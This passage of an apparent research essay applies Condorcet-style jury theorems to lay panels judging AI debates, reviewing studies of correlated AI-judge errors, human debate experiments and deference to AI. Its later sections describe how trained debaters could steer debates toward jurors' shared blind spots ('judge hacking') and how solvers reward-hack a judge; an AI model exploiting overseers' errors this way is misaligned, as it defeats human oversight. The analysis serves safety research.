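Information about pairs of votes is therefore not enough, and some models also include correlations among three or more votes. Serguei Kaniovski explored such models in 2010, and Arrhenius and Markström cite his work to support the claim that juries with different correlations can have the same accuracy. The basic formula in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) adjusts Condorcet's formula only for correlations between pairs of votes, but an appendix adds a term for groups of three.

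For a panel of three in the 80/20 example, the pairwise formula gives an accuracy of 65.8%, and adding the third-order term gives the true figure of 67.0%. The third-order correlation is negative here because misleading transcripts are rare but juror accuracy on them is far below average. With three jurors, a negative third-order correlation raises the majority's accuracy.

The pairwise formula cannot describe a panel of 101 jurors with the example's correlation of 0.11. For a panel that size, it allows a correlation of at most 0.01 to 0.02, depending on p, because larger values would give some outcomes negative probability. The limit comes from setting all the higher-order correlations to zero. Kaniovski and Zaigraev attribute it mainly to exchangeability, the assumption that jurors are statistically interchangeable, but jurors who always vote identically are also interchangeable, and their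 correlation is 1. When jurors share a transcript, the higher-order correlations are not zero, because a misleading debate affects whole groups of jurors at once. Kaniovski and Zaigraev recommend their model for committees rather than electorates.

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that suitable voting rules still converge on the correct answer as the population grows if the average covariance between voters shrinks to zero. This can happen in a social network where each person is linked to relatively few others. People's opinions may be strongly tied to those of their friends and colleagues, but almost all pairs of voters in a large country are strangers. The theorem does not apply to a lay panel, because the shared transcript links every pair of jurors. The covariance between any two jurors is the variance of q, which is 0.0256 in the example however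 many jurors there are.

The model from Ladha's 1993 theorem best fits an audience watching a single debate, since choosing the voters by lottery and having them vote in secret makes their votes independent given q. It also covers every mixture in the table above. However, it requires the whole distribution of q, which p and ρ determine only if one assumes its shape. A common choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With p = 0.62 and ρ = 0.11, it gives a ceiling of about 77%, but the table shows how far off this could be if the shape is wrong.

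### Correlated errors among AI judges

Researchers have measured these correlations in panels of AI models, which developers use to grade other models' output. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven developers. In the main experiment, the models decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer.

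The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula above, the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not have raised that above about 2.6. Five judges provided 90% as many independent votes as nine. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error rates, allowing for the difficulty of each item, and their majority was right on about 94% of the pairs. The nine models were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

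Two models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than two from different developers, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Ambiguity in some of these sentence pairs probably explains part of the result, since a model that disagrees with most annotators on an ambiguous pair has not necessarily made a mistake. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were worth 2.7 votes instead of 2.2. But ambiguity cannot be the main explanation, because the models were worth only 2.0 votes on a separate test with fixed correct answers, in which they chose the better of two responses.

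Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, built juries differently, by asking one model the same question several times with some randomness in its answers. On 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation between votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.04 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone and 48.2% of the time in a majority of five. Because the model alone was right less than half the time, Condorcet's formula predicts that a majority of five independent votes would be right only about 43% of the time. The model's votes were so alike that jury size made little difference to accuracy.

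Yang and colleagues also tested a correction that assumes the probability of a correct vote varies between questions according to a beta distribution. For each jury, they set the distribution's parameters to ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the accuracy of a single vote, ρ is the estimated correlation, and s = 1/ρ − 1. Averaging the majority's accuracy over that distribution gives the beta-binomial prediction, which was typically within one percentage point of the observed accuracy and never off by more than two. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine points.

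This is good evidence for correcting for correlation, but weaker evidence for the beta distribution itself. When the correlation ρ is close to 1, nearly every verdict is unanimous, and the majority's accuracy stays close to p under any distribution. The choice of distribution matters much more when ρ is 0.1, because a large panel's accuracy then depends on how many transcripts have a probability of a correct vote just above one half and how many just below.

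### What to measure in people

None of these numbers can substitute for a measurement of the correlation between human jurors. Asking one model five times is more like asking one person five times than asking five people. The nine models in Kohli's panel came from different companies, but their developers trained them on overlapping text with similar methods, and Kohli selected them by hand. A lottery draws people with different educations, occupations and political views. The models also weren't reading debates, and ρ depends on the material as well as the judges. Human jurors could be less correlated than the models because they are more varied, or more correlated if skilled debaters lead most of them to the same mistake.

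Kohli offers a rough comparison with people. Ten labels per sentence pair, drawn from the human annotators, were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. The 0.11 in the 80/20 example lies within that range, but this is not evidence that the example is realistic, because Kohli defined the correct answer as the one most annotators chose. If most of them made the same mistake, it counted as correct. In tasks with two options, this definition makes q at least one half on every item, which excludes the misleading items that limit a large panel's accuracy.

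A useful experiment would need debates on questions whose answers the researchers know independently of the vote, and many jurors for each transcript. Two jurors per transcript would be enough to estimate ρ, given enough transcripts, because the researchers would only have to compare p² with how often both jurors were right. Finding the ceiling would take more jurors per transcript. With ten jurors, the share who vote correctly typically differs from q by about 16 percentage points, so a transcript with q = 0.45 looks much like one with q = 0.55. With 100 jurors, the typical error is five points, which is still too large for the closest cases but small enough to identify transcripts that clearly mislead.

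The researchers would also have to subtract this sampling error from the observed spread. In the 80/20 example, the true variance of q is 0.0256, but with ten readers per transcript the observed shares would have a variance of about 0.047. Treating all of that as real variation between transcripts would nearly double the estimate of ρ and make the panel's maximum worth seem to be about five votes instead of nine.

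They would also need several debates on each question, because with only one they couldn't tell why q varies. In the 80/20 example, perhaps the public holds a misconception about one question in five that no debate dispels. Or perhaps every question has a one-in-five chance of producing a bad transcript. A panel that reads one transcript has the same accuracy and the same ρ in both cases. But a fresh debate with new jurors could expose an error caused by a bad transcript, while an error caused by a public misconception would recur.

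Fifty questions, with four debates on each and 100 readers per debate, would require 20,000 judgements. One person could make several of them, as long as they never read two debates on the same question, since what they learned from one would affect their vote on the other.

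## Whether lay judges of AI debates do better than chance

Jurors can do better than chance on average even when a large panel would usually be wrong. Suppose q, a juror's chance of being right on a given transcript, is 0.9 on 40% of transcripts and 0.4 on the other 60%. A randomly chosen juror is then right 60% of the time, but the majority of a very large panel is right only 40% of the time.

The problem would not show up in a small panel. Three jurors who share a transcript reach the right verdict with probability 3q² − 2q³, which is 0.972 on the good transcripts and 0.352 on the misleading ones. The average over all transcripts is 0.600, exactly a single juror's accuracy. A panel of eleven would be right 55% of the time and a panel of 101 about 41%.

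Researchers have measured the average, p, in several experiments, with mixed results, but they have usually collected only a few judgements of each debate.

### Debates about a hidden text

Early experiments with human judges used reading comprehension. The judge had to answer a hard question about a long text without full access to the text, while two debaters argued for different answers. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found that short debates did not make judges more accurate (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022).

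Later teams had more success by letting the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is right half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and their non-expert human judges were right up to 88% of the time. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

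A lay panel probably would not reach 88%, because the hidden text makes the judge's job easier. Debaters in these experiments can support a claim with a verified quotation, so the judge has some evidence that neither side could have invented. Two systems arguing about immigration policy would have no single text that settles the matter. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks without a hidden text and used AI models as judges. Carro and colleagues note in their review of the field that debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly on those tasks.

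*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain the mixed results. It concludes that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. On code and logic tasks where the AI critic was no better at this than the judge, debate made no difference. This makes sense because an honest debater who cannot find the flaw in the opponent's answer has nothing useful to show the judge.

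Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, and also when judge and debaters were the same model. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate, but they call this interpretation tentative. Their human judges do not fit it well, because they presumably knew far less than the debaters yet benefited more from debate than most of the AI judges did.

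Researchers have since begun to train models through debate instead of only instructing them to argue. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that this training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found that it improved accuracy on mathematical problems, although the debaters also learned to exploit the weaker model that judged them. These results advance the original proposal but provide little evidence of how accurate people would be as judges.

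### Unfamiliar science

The most direct evidence on lay judges comes from Carro and colleagues, whose debaters had no privileged text to quote from. They recruited 507 participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, and ran five experiments. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, including nuclear fusion, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft, with ten questions on each. One question, about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, paired a true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market with a false statement that it funded exploratory research and lost interest after concluding that such flights were not viable.

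Participants first said which of two general statements about the topic they believed, for instance whether anyone had ever built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers used these answers to keep the numbers of informed and misinformed participants roughly equal in each experiment, sometimes by randomly discarding responses from the larger group. Each participant then judged only one debate, choosing between the two specific statements before and after reading it. Debates had three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

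In the main experiment, 92 people read a debate and answered alone. Before the debate, 38 were right, and afterwards 53 were. Nineteen had switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only four had switched the other way. In a separate group of 80 who questioned a single AI adviser, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. Average confidence still rose more with the adviser (from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100) than with the debate (from 58 to 68).

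This is good evidence that reading a debate helped, but it does not by itself show that the readers beat chance. The significance test compares accuracy after the debate with accuracy before it, and this group happened to start unusually low, at 41.3%. With 92 people, the final figure of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so 50% is within the range.

In two of the other experiments, participants also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. The three experiments together had 324 participants, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The margin of error is about five points, so lay judges did slightly better than chance on these questions. The margin would be wider for science questions in general, because the debates covered only ten topics.

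The debates may also have taught people something about the topic, beyond which of two statements to pick. Another 89 participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. The difference is not statistically significant, but 58.4% is close to the accuracy of people who answered the question they had read about.

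### Informed and misinformed judges

These averages combine two groups with very different accuracy. In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people whose general belief about the topic was true, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among people whose general belief was false. The misinformed participants gained more but were still wrong more often than right. Carro and colleagues found that misinformed participants' accuracy did not exceed 48% in any experiment with human judges.

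For a panel chosen by lot, q therefore depends on how common the misconception is. Let g be the share of citizens whose general belief is true, and suppose that both groups judge as accurately as they did in the main experiment. A randomly chosen citizen would then be right with probability

0.702g + 0.444(1 − g).

More than half of citizens vote correctly after the debate only if g, the informed share of the public, is above about 0.22. If half the public is informed, 57% of citizens vote correctly, and a large panel is almost certain to be right. If only one citizen in ten is informed, 47% vote correctly, and a large enough panel is almost certain to be wrong.

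The calculation is rough, because debates differ in quality and the figure for misinformed participants comes from 45 people. But it shows how much the result depends on the sample. The researchers balanced their participants, so their average applies to a public that is about evenly divided. They report that the sample was reasonably balanced before they adjusted it, so an even division may be realistic for these ten topics. It would not be realistic for a question that nearly everyone starts out wrong about, which is when a lay panel would most need a good debate.

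### Groups of three

Carro and colleagues took 216 people who had read a debate and answered alone, sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three, and counted the votes in each group. The voting results are therefore a reanalysis of the experiments already described. The groups still resemble very small lay panels with a secret ballot, because the three members had read the same debate and had not yet discussed it with anyone.

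The number of groups with a correct majority thus rose from 31 (43.1%) before the debate to 45 (62.5%) after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave 33 (45.8%) and 47 (65.3%), only two more correct groups each time. The results for individuals are better evidence that confidence is somewhat related to accuracy. Among those who were at least 75% confident after reading a debate, 74.0% were right, compared with 61.3% of individuals at all confidence levels.

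The statistically significant result is again the effect of reading the debate. The researchers did not test whether groups of three beat individuals, and 72 groups are too few to show whether they do. They also do not report how often the 216 people were right individually. The prediction of 66.7% for three independent jurors assumes that each was right 61.3% of the time. If the rate was instead 58.6%, the average across the three experiments that supplied the voters, a majority of three independent jurors would be right 62.8% of the time, which is almost exactly the groups' accuracy.

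The margin of error is about eleven points, so the observed 62.5% is compatible with either prediction. It is also compatible with votes so strongly correlated that the majority does no better than one juror, and even with a public that judges 40% of transcripts very well and the rest badly, as in the opening example. A large panel drawn from such a public would usually be wrong. Out of 72 groups, the majority would be right in about 47 if jurors were independent with p = 0.6, and in about 43 if they faced that mixture of transcripts. Researchers would need roughly 800 groups to distinguish these two cases reliably by counting correct majorities, even if they knew p exactly.

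The researchers have made their data public, so someone could use it to estimate ρ, the pairwise correlation between human judges' votes on AI debates. With 72 groups, however, the margin of error would be about 0.13, too large to reliably distinguish independent votes from the correlation of 0.11 in the 80/20 example.

Prior beliefs also made a large difference to the groups. Where at least two of the three members were informed, debate raised the number of correct majorities from 24 to 30 out of 36. Where at least two were misinformed, debate raised it from 7 to 15 out of 36, so most majorities were still wrong.

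The individual accuracies suggest that one informed juror can make a panel much more accurate. Three independent jurors who are each right 44.4% of the time would, by majority vote, be right 42% of the time. Replacing one of them with a juror who is right 70.2% of the time raises this to 54%.

AI judges were much more sensitive to the majority's prior belief. The researchers instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief, and built pairs of panels that differed only in one judge's belief. After a debate, panels of three were right 95.5% of the time when two judges held the true belief and 12.1% of the time when two held the false one. With seven judges, the figures were 91.9% and 20.7%. Averaged over both kinds of panel, accuracy was slightly above chance, at 53.8% with three judges and 56.3% with seven, a difference that was not statistically significant.

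People would probably not divide as sharply as the AI judges did. The AI judges were instructed to answer from an assigned point of view, which may partly explain why they didn't change their answers. When single copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with the false belief read a debate, their accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, whereas the accuracy of misinformed people more than doubled.

Discussion did not improve the human judges' accuracy. In one experiment, 127 people who had read a debate discussed it in small groups by text chat for three to ten minutes. Six switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it, so accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, people discussed the debate with two AI judges assigned to opposite sides, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance. These results are weak evidence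 about longer discussions, such as citizens' assemblies, where people may deliberate for days. But they are a reason not to treat a panel's growing confidence as a sign that it is getting closer to the truth.

### Strong prior beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm convictions. They selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates on Prolific. These participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones at blocking airborne bacteria and viruses. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles.

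In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, using reference sources, and the participant could question either of them. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for a verdict that was right half the time. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Participants | Debate: before and after | Single adviser: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
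| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate improved accuracy relative to the single adviser by 15.2 percentage points for mainstream participants and 4.7 for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics was not statistically significant. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its advantage over the adviser was larger for mainstream participants because the adviser made them less accurate, while it made sceptics more accurate.

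Debate did help people who were already right keep their verdict. Among mainstream participants, someone abandoned a correct verdict in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with the adviser. In the two groups combined, participants who started with the right verdict gave it up about half the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

These sceptics were right much more often than the misinformed participants in the science experiments, who were right only 20% of the time before the debate and 44% after it. The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the gap. Carro and colleagues wrote each false statement to fit the participants' misconception, so anyone who held the misconception had a reason to choose that statement. A sceptic about COVID-19, by contrast, can still judge correctly that a surgical mask filters better than a homemade one. A misconception is therefore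 more likely to mislead a panel when the answer depends directly on it, and a survey of jurors' general attitudes would not necessarily reveal this risk.

The published version of the study adds claims about climate change, on which people also tend to hold firm beliefs. Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat the single adviser by 4% to 10% across both subjects, and that its lead was largest when mainstream participants judged COVID-19 claims. Debate's advantage therefore seems to extend beyond one controversy.

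An accuracy of 70% is well above chance, even when we account for the 448 debate sessions coming from at most 68 people. But we can learn almost nothing from the experiment about how q varies. There were fewer than four sessions per claim on average. Each session also produced a different transcript because participants asked their own questions, whereas the members of a lay panel all read the same transcript.

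### Deferring to the AI

In both sets of experiments, the single adviser was wrong about half the time, so anyone who always agreed with it would have done no better than chance. Judges of a debate should easily do better than that. But AI systems in ordinary use are right much more often, and people who know this may defer to them.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) examined this more realistic case in two studies, reported in *Confirmation bias*. They told participants that the AI model was correct most of the time, but not always. In the first study, 192 people answered questions that were hard for anyone without specialist knowledge, and on which the model, an early version of GPT-4, was right 75% of the time. Everyone could converse freely with the model, but half the participants first had to read arguments it had written for both possible answers. Reading both sides made people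 more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but not more accurate overall.

In the second study, participants received long answers from the model and checked them online, some with research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. This is discouraging, because checking sources is what we would hope a conscientious juror would do. People who expect a system to be right may read what they find as confirmation.

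Deference to the AI would be especially damaging in a panel, because the jurors would all make the same mistakes. If the jurors know which answer the AI favours and always accept it, and the AI is right on 75% of questions, each juror beats chance, but a panel of a thousand gives the same answers as the AI alone.

Beating chance is too low a standard in such a case. The panel is useful only if it corrects more of the AI's mistakes than it introduces. The first study is somewhat encouraging, since reading both sides helped on exactly the questions where deference fails. But it did not test full debate, because neither side responded to the other's argument.

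Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more optimistic experiment from 2022, in which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found that people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either did alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the success may therefore have come from participants answering from their own knowledge where they could and accepting the model's answer otherwise. This strategy helps only while people can answer questions that the model gets wrong. As models improve, it will contribute less to human accuracy, and judges will have to rely on assessing the arguments.

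### From paid participants to citizens chosen by lot

All three of these teams recruited through Prolific, whose users sign up to do online studies for pay. Carro and colleagues accepted only native English speakers with a good record on the platform. They kept 507 of roughly 690 recruits, excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. A citizens' panel would be more varied, and its organisers could hardly discard the votes of jurors who had not paid attention.

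Inattentive jurors do limited harm if they vote at random. If a share a of the public would toss a coin and the rest would judge correctly with probability q, the overall probability of a correct vote is

(1 − a)q + a/2.

Jurors who guess at random bring q, the probability that a randomly chosen juror votes correctly, closer to one half but not past it. If a transcript had q = 0.6 among attentive readers and a quarter of citizens tossed coins instead of reading it, q would be 0.575 overall. A very large panel would still reach the same verdicts, but a smaller one would need about 1.8 times as many jurors to be equally reliable.

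The harm is greater if inattentive jurors vote for whatever they already believed. Suppose a transcript would persuade 55% of attentive readers of the truth, but only 30% of the public starts with the right answer. If a quarter of jurors ignore the debate, the share of correct votes is 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.4875, and a large panel will be wrong more often than right. Excluding inattentive participants may therefore make debates look more effective than they would be with a real cross-section of the public. But citizens who accept an invitation to serve may take the task more seriously than people paid by the hour for a short online survey. They might also have more to read than the few hundred words in each of the science debates.

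The experiments also used questions with known answers, because the researchers could not have measured accuracy without them. Carro and colleagues explain that the subjects on which people hold the strongest beliefs, such as divisive political issues, often have no objective answer. The only earlier debate experiment they know of that used subjective questions, their own from 2025, measured how persuasive the debaters were. They point out that a shift in judges' opinions on such questions would not necessarily mean that the judgements had improved. Readers therefore cannot assume that the accuracies of 59% and 70% apply to a panel deciding which of two immigration policies is better.

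Even for factual questions, the existing experiments do not show how often a transcript misleads most of its readers. The three science experiments that measured a debate's effect on the question debated had 324 participants and 100 questions, or about three people per question. If two of three readers choose the wrong answer, q could easily be 0.3 or 0.6.

The average accuracy of 59% also comes from debates in which the two debaters argued for assigned statements without knowing what the participants believed, and neither was trying to exploit the judges' particular weaknesses. A system that had learned which jurors were misinformed, and about what, could produce very different transcripts, to which these results may not apply.

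## Whether debaters can push a panel below chance

Condorcet's theorem treats competence as a property of the voters. In an AI debate, competence also depends on the debaters, because they write the evidence and their training rewards them for winning votes. Training could therefore change how often a transcript misleads most of its readers.

Jurors do worse than chance only if their mistakes favour the false answer. Jurors who understood nothing would just guess, and if both debaters misled jurors equally well, their successes would cancel out over many debates. Mistakes could favour the false answer because a question usually has one true answer and many false ones. In the original proposal each system picks its own answer, so a system arguing for a falsehood can pick the one people find most believable.

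### Ordinary questions and the ones debaters choose

In AI debate theory, debaters break a hard question into smaller claims until they reach one that a person can judge. Hilton and Irving (2025), of UK AISI, consider what happens when people misjudge some of these claims. Random mistakes do little harm, because the organisers can ask more people. Systematic mistakes, where most people misjudge the same claim, are more dangerous. Hilton and Irving assume that people are wrong about at most a small fraction of claims, written ε, but that nobody knows which ones.

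How reassuring a small ε is depends on which claims one counts. Hilton and Irving distinguish the natural distribution, which is the questions that people normally answer, from the induced distribution, which is the claims that debates come down to once the debaters have learned to play well. They warn that the two are very different. Trained debaters might keep steering towards strange questions that make up a tiny part of the natural distribution, and people might be wrong about most of them.

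Suppose most people judge 95% of ordinary claims correctly and are firmly wrong about the other 5%. If each debate depended on one ordinary claim picked at random, a large panel would be right 95% of the time. Now suppose the false side can make the debate depend on any one of 14 claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being one that people get wrong, and always picks such a claim if there is one. The probability that none of the 14 is such a claim is 0.95¹⁴, or 0.49, so the panel is right in slightly less than half of all debates. With 50 claims to choose from, the panel is right in only 8% of debates, although its jurors would still score 95% on a test of ordinary claims.

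Debaters could learn to push a panel below chance without a theory of human error, because training strengthens whatever won votes before. If the false side tends to win debates that depend on a certain kind of claim, the debater arguing that side will learn to raise such claims more often. It may also learn which settings make people misjudge a claim. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, name biased and context-sensitive judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. For example, people might misjudge a claim at the end of a debate even if they would judge it correctly in a survey.

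Hilton and Irving propose a partial remedy for debates in which Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob may overrule people's answers to some of the smaller questions, as long as the questions he would overrule make up at most a fraction ε of an agreed distribution. If both debaters had unlimited ability, Alice would win exactly when she had an argument that would hold up even if people's answers were wrong on any such fraction of the questions. But the organisers have to choose the distribution. If they use the natural one, which they may not know, a small fraction of it could still include most of the questions that decide debates.

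The remedy could also make true answers impossible to defend. A reader of the proposal pointed out that the case for a specialised claim may rest on a handful of answers that together make up far less than ε of all questions. Bob could then overrule all of them. Another reader asked how anyone could check ε on questions without known answers. One suggestion was to have teams of experts spend more time on a sample of the questions. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little, though the person who suggested it conceded that this sets ε by what is competitive rather than what is safe.

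### Why more jurors do not help

A larger panel removes errors that differ from juror to juror but makes shared errors more certain. AISI lists many sources of systematic error in human judgement, including idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. Debaters don't need to know who is on the panel to learn to exploit the ones that most people share. Drawing jurors by lot keeps debaters from studying the individuals in advance, but they can still study the public.

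Suppose a juror is right 80% of the time when a debate depends on an ordinary claim, but only 30% of the time when it depends on a shared blind spot. The table shows what happens as debaters learn to steer debates towards blind spots.

| Debates that turn on a blind spot | One juror is right | A panel of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78% | 95% |
| 30% | 65% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% |
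| 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 40% | 20% |

Before the debaters are trained, the panel looks much better than a single juror. It loses this advantage once 40% of debates depend on a blind spot, and above 50% it does worse than chance, although a single juror still beats chance until the figure reaches 60%. Organisers who tested their panel only on debates between untrained systems would see the result in the first row and could reasonably conclude that they should recruit more jurors.

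A large panel also increases the reward for finding a blind spot. Steering the debate into one raises the false side's chance of winning from 20% to 70% with a single juror, and from almost zero to almost 100% with a panel of 101. The organisers can keep this incentive from growing with the panel during training by rewarding each debater in proportion to its share of the vote instead of rewarding only the winner, because the average share is the same for a panel of any size. Debaters would still gain from finding a blind spot.

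Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call the exploitation of judges' errors "judge hacking". According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris et al. show how systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Voudouris et al. also predict that a majority vote will preserve an error that the judges share, even if the panel is enlarged.

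A diverse panel is harder to mislead if people in different groups have different blind spots. Suppose that the public consists of three equal groups, each wrong about its own 5% of claims, and that the groups' errors are independent. A claim that misleads only one group leaves two thirds of the public voting correctly. To mislead a majority, the false side needs a claim that at least two groups get wrong, and only 0.7% of claims qualify. It would then need about 96 claims to choose from, instead of 14, to win more than half of all debates. The false side can still win, and diversity helps less if the groups' errors overlap. Choosing a panel by lottery gives it roughly the diversity of the public, but doesn't protect against mistakes that nearly everyone makes.

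The experimental evidence on diversity comes from AI judges who discussed the debate. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of seven different models with varied demographic personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%. The experiment does not show whether the models or the personas caused the difference, and the researchers did not test diverse panels that voted without discussion, which would be closer to a secret ballot. They add that their results describe average cases because the debaters argued for assigned statements. Voudouris, Witte and Akata, however, think the crucial test is the worst claim a debater could steer towards.

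### An equally able opponent

The calculations above leave out the honest debater's response, which the case for AI debate rests on. The honest debater is as capable as its opponent, often because the two are copies of the same system, and it is rewarded for exposing the error that would otherwise lose it the debate. If the dishonest debater steers towards a claim that people tend to misjudge, the honest one can explain the mistake or return to a claim that people judge well. Each copy can also learn whatever training teaches the other about human error. Lying is risky too, because jurors who see one lie exposed may stop believing the liar about everything else.

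Some researchers expect stronger debaters to make debate safer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael expect debates between more skilled models to produce more accurate judgements, as long as the models' skill at refuting arguments grows along with their skill at making them. In their experiment, training models to win debates made a model judge more accurate in debates about a text. Michael and colleagues predict in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that punishing exposed lies will help judges more as debaters improve.

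An honest debater can make the panel much more accurate even by correcting only some of the jurors' mistakes. In the example where the debater on the false side had 50 claims to choose from, the panel was right in 8% of debates. If the honest debater could correct the jurors' mistake half the time, the panel would be right in 54% of debates, and if the honest debater succeeded nine times out of ten, it would be right in 91%. The dispute is therefore mostly about how often jurors accept a correct refutation of something they are inclined to believe.

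Even with an ideal judge, the debater arguing for the true answer can lose. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, by Kovařík and Carey, models a debate in which each statement reveals one feature of the world, such as one pixel of an image. The debaters never lie, because the judge could check and punish a false statement. The judge also updates correctly on each feature. The true answer wins if it depends on no more features than there are rounds, because either debater can then reveal everything relevant alone. With even one more relevant feature, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible.

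One reason is that a true answer may take longer to establish than a false one. Suppose that a bridge is safe only if all ten of its parts are sound, and that the judge begins by giving each part an even chance of being sound. All ten are sound, but the debate has only five rounds. The honest debater shows that five parts are sound, while its opponent makes true but irrelevant points. The judge now puts the probability that the bridge is safe at (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, and wrongly decides that it is unsafe, even though neither debater lied and the calculation was correct. Adding a hundred judges of this kind would not help, because they would all vote the same way.

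Real jurors might do better here, because they could ask why the opponent never named a defective part when one turn would have been enough. Kovařík and Carey's judge draws no conclusions from silence, whereas Irving and colleagues' case for debate relies on judges who do. But jurors can infer less from silence when a debater can fill its turns with other plausible objections. Kovařík and Carey also describe questions on which one side can raise doubts that take longer to answer than to raise, and others on which each new fact reverses the judge's opinion, so the last speaker has the advantage. They leave biased judges to future work, but suggest that failures rare with an ideal judge might become the norm with a biased one.

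AISI recalls experiments with people at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win with arguments whose flaws were hard to find. An opponent who is sure an argument is flawed may still be unable to show jurors where the flaw is, so equally able debaters may not have equal chances of winning. Michael and colleagues compare this with American criminal trials, where the prosecution's greater resources distort outcomes. Using two copies of one system removes the imbalance in resources, but one copy may still have the harder case to explain.

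### Training debaters against a judge

Researchers have begun to test the optimistic case by optimising AI systems against AI judges on tasks where they can check the answers. Optimisation can mislead a judge even without training, when a system submits whichever of its answers the judge rates highest. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, tried this on ten coding problems with up to 20 attempts at each. As the number of attempts rose, the judge accepted more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic to argue against the solution removed this effect. Ten problems are too few to measure the size of the benefit, but the result is what a defender of debate would predict.

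Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a much larger test on competition-style mathematics. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct. The judge saw only the solution in one version of the test, while in the other a critic first argued that the solution was wrong. The critic's reward rose as the solver's fell. The same model played both solver and critic and learned from both roles.

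Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to satisfy the judge instead of solving the problems. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the higher peak, since developers who cannot check the answers would not know when to stop training. They also found that a solver instructed to give wrong answers learned to give right ones during training. They suspect it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a mistake.

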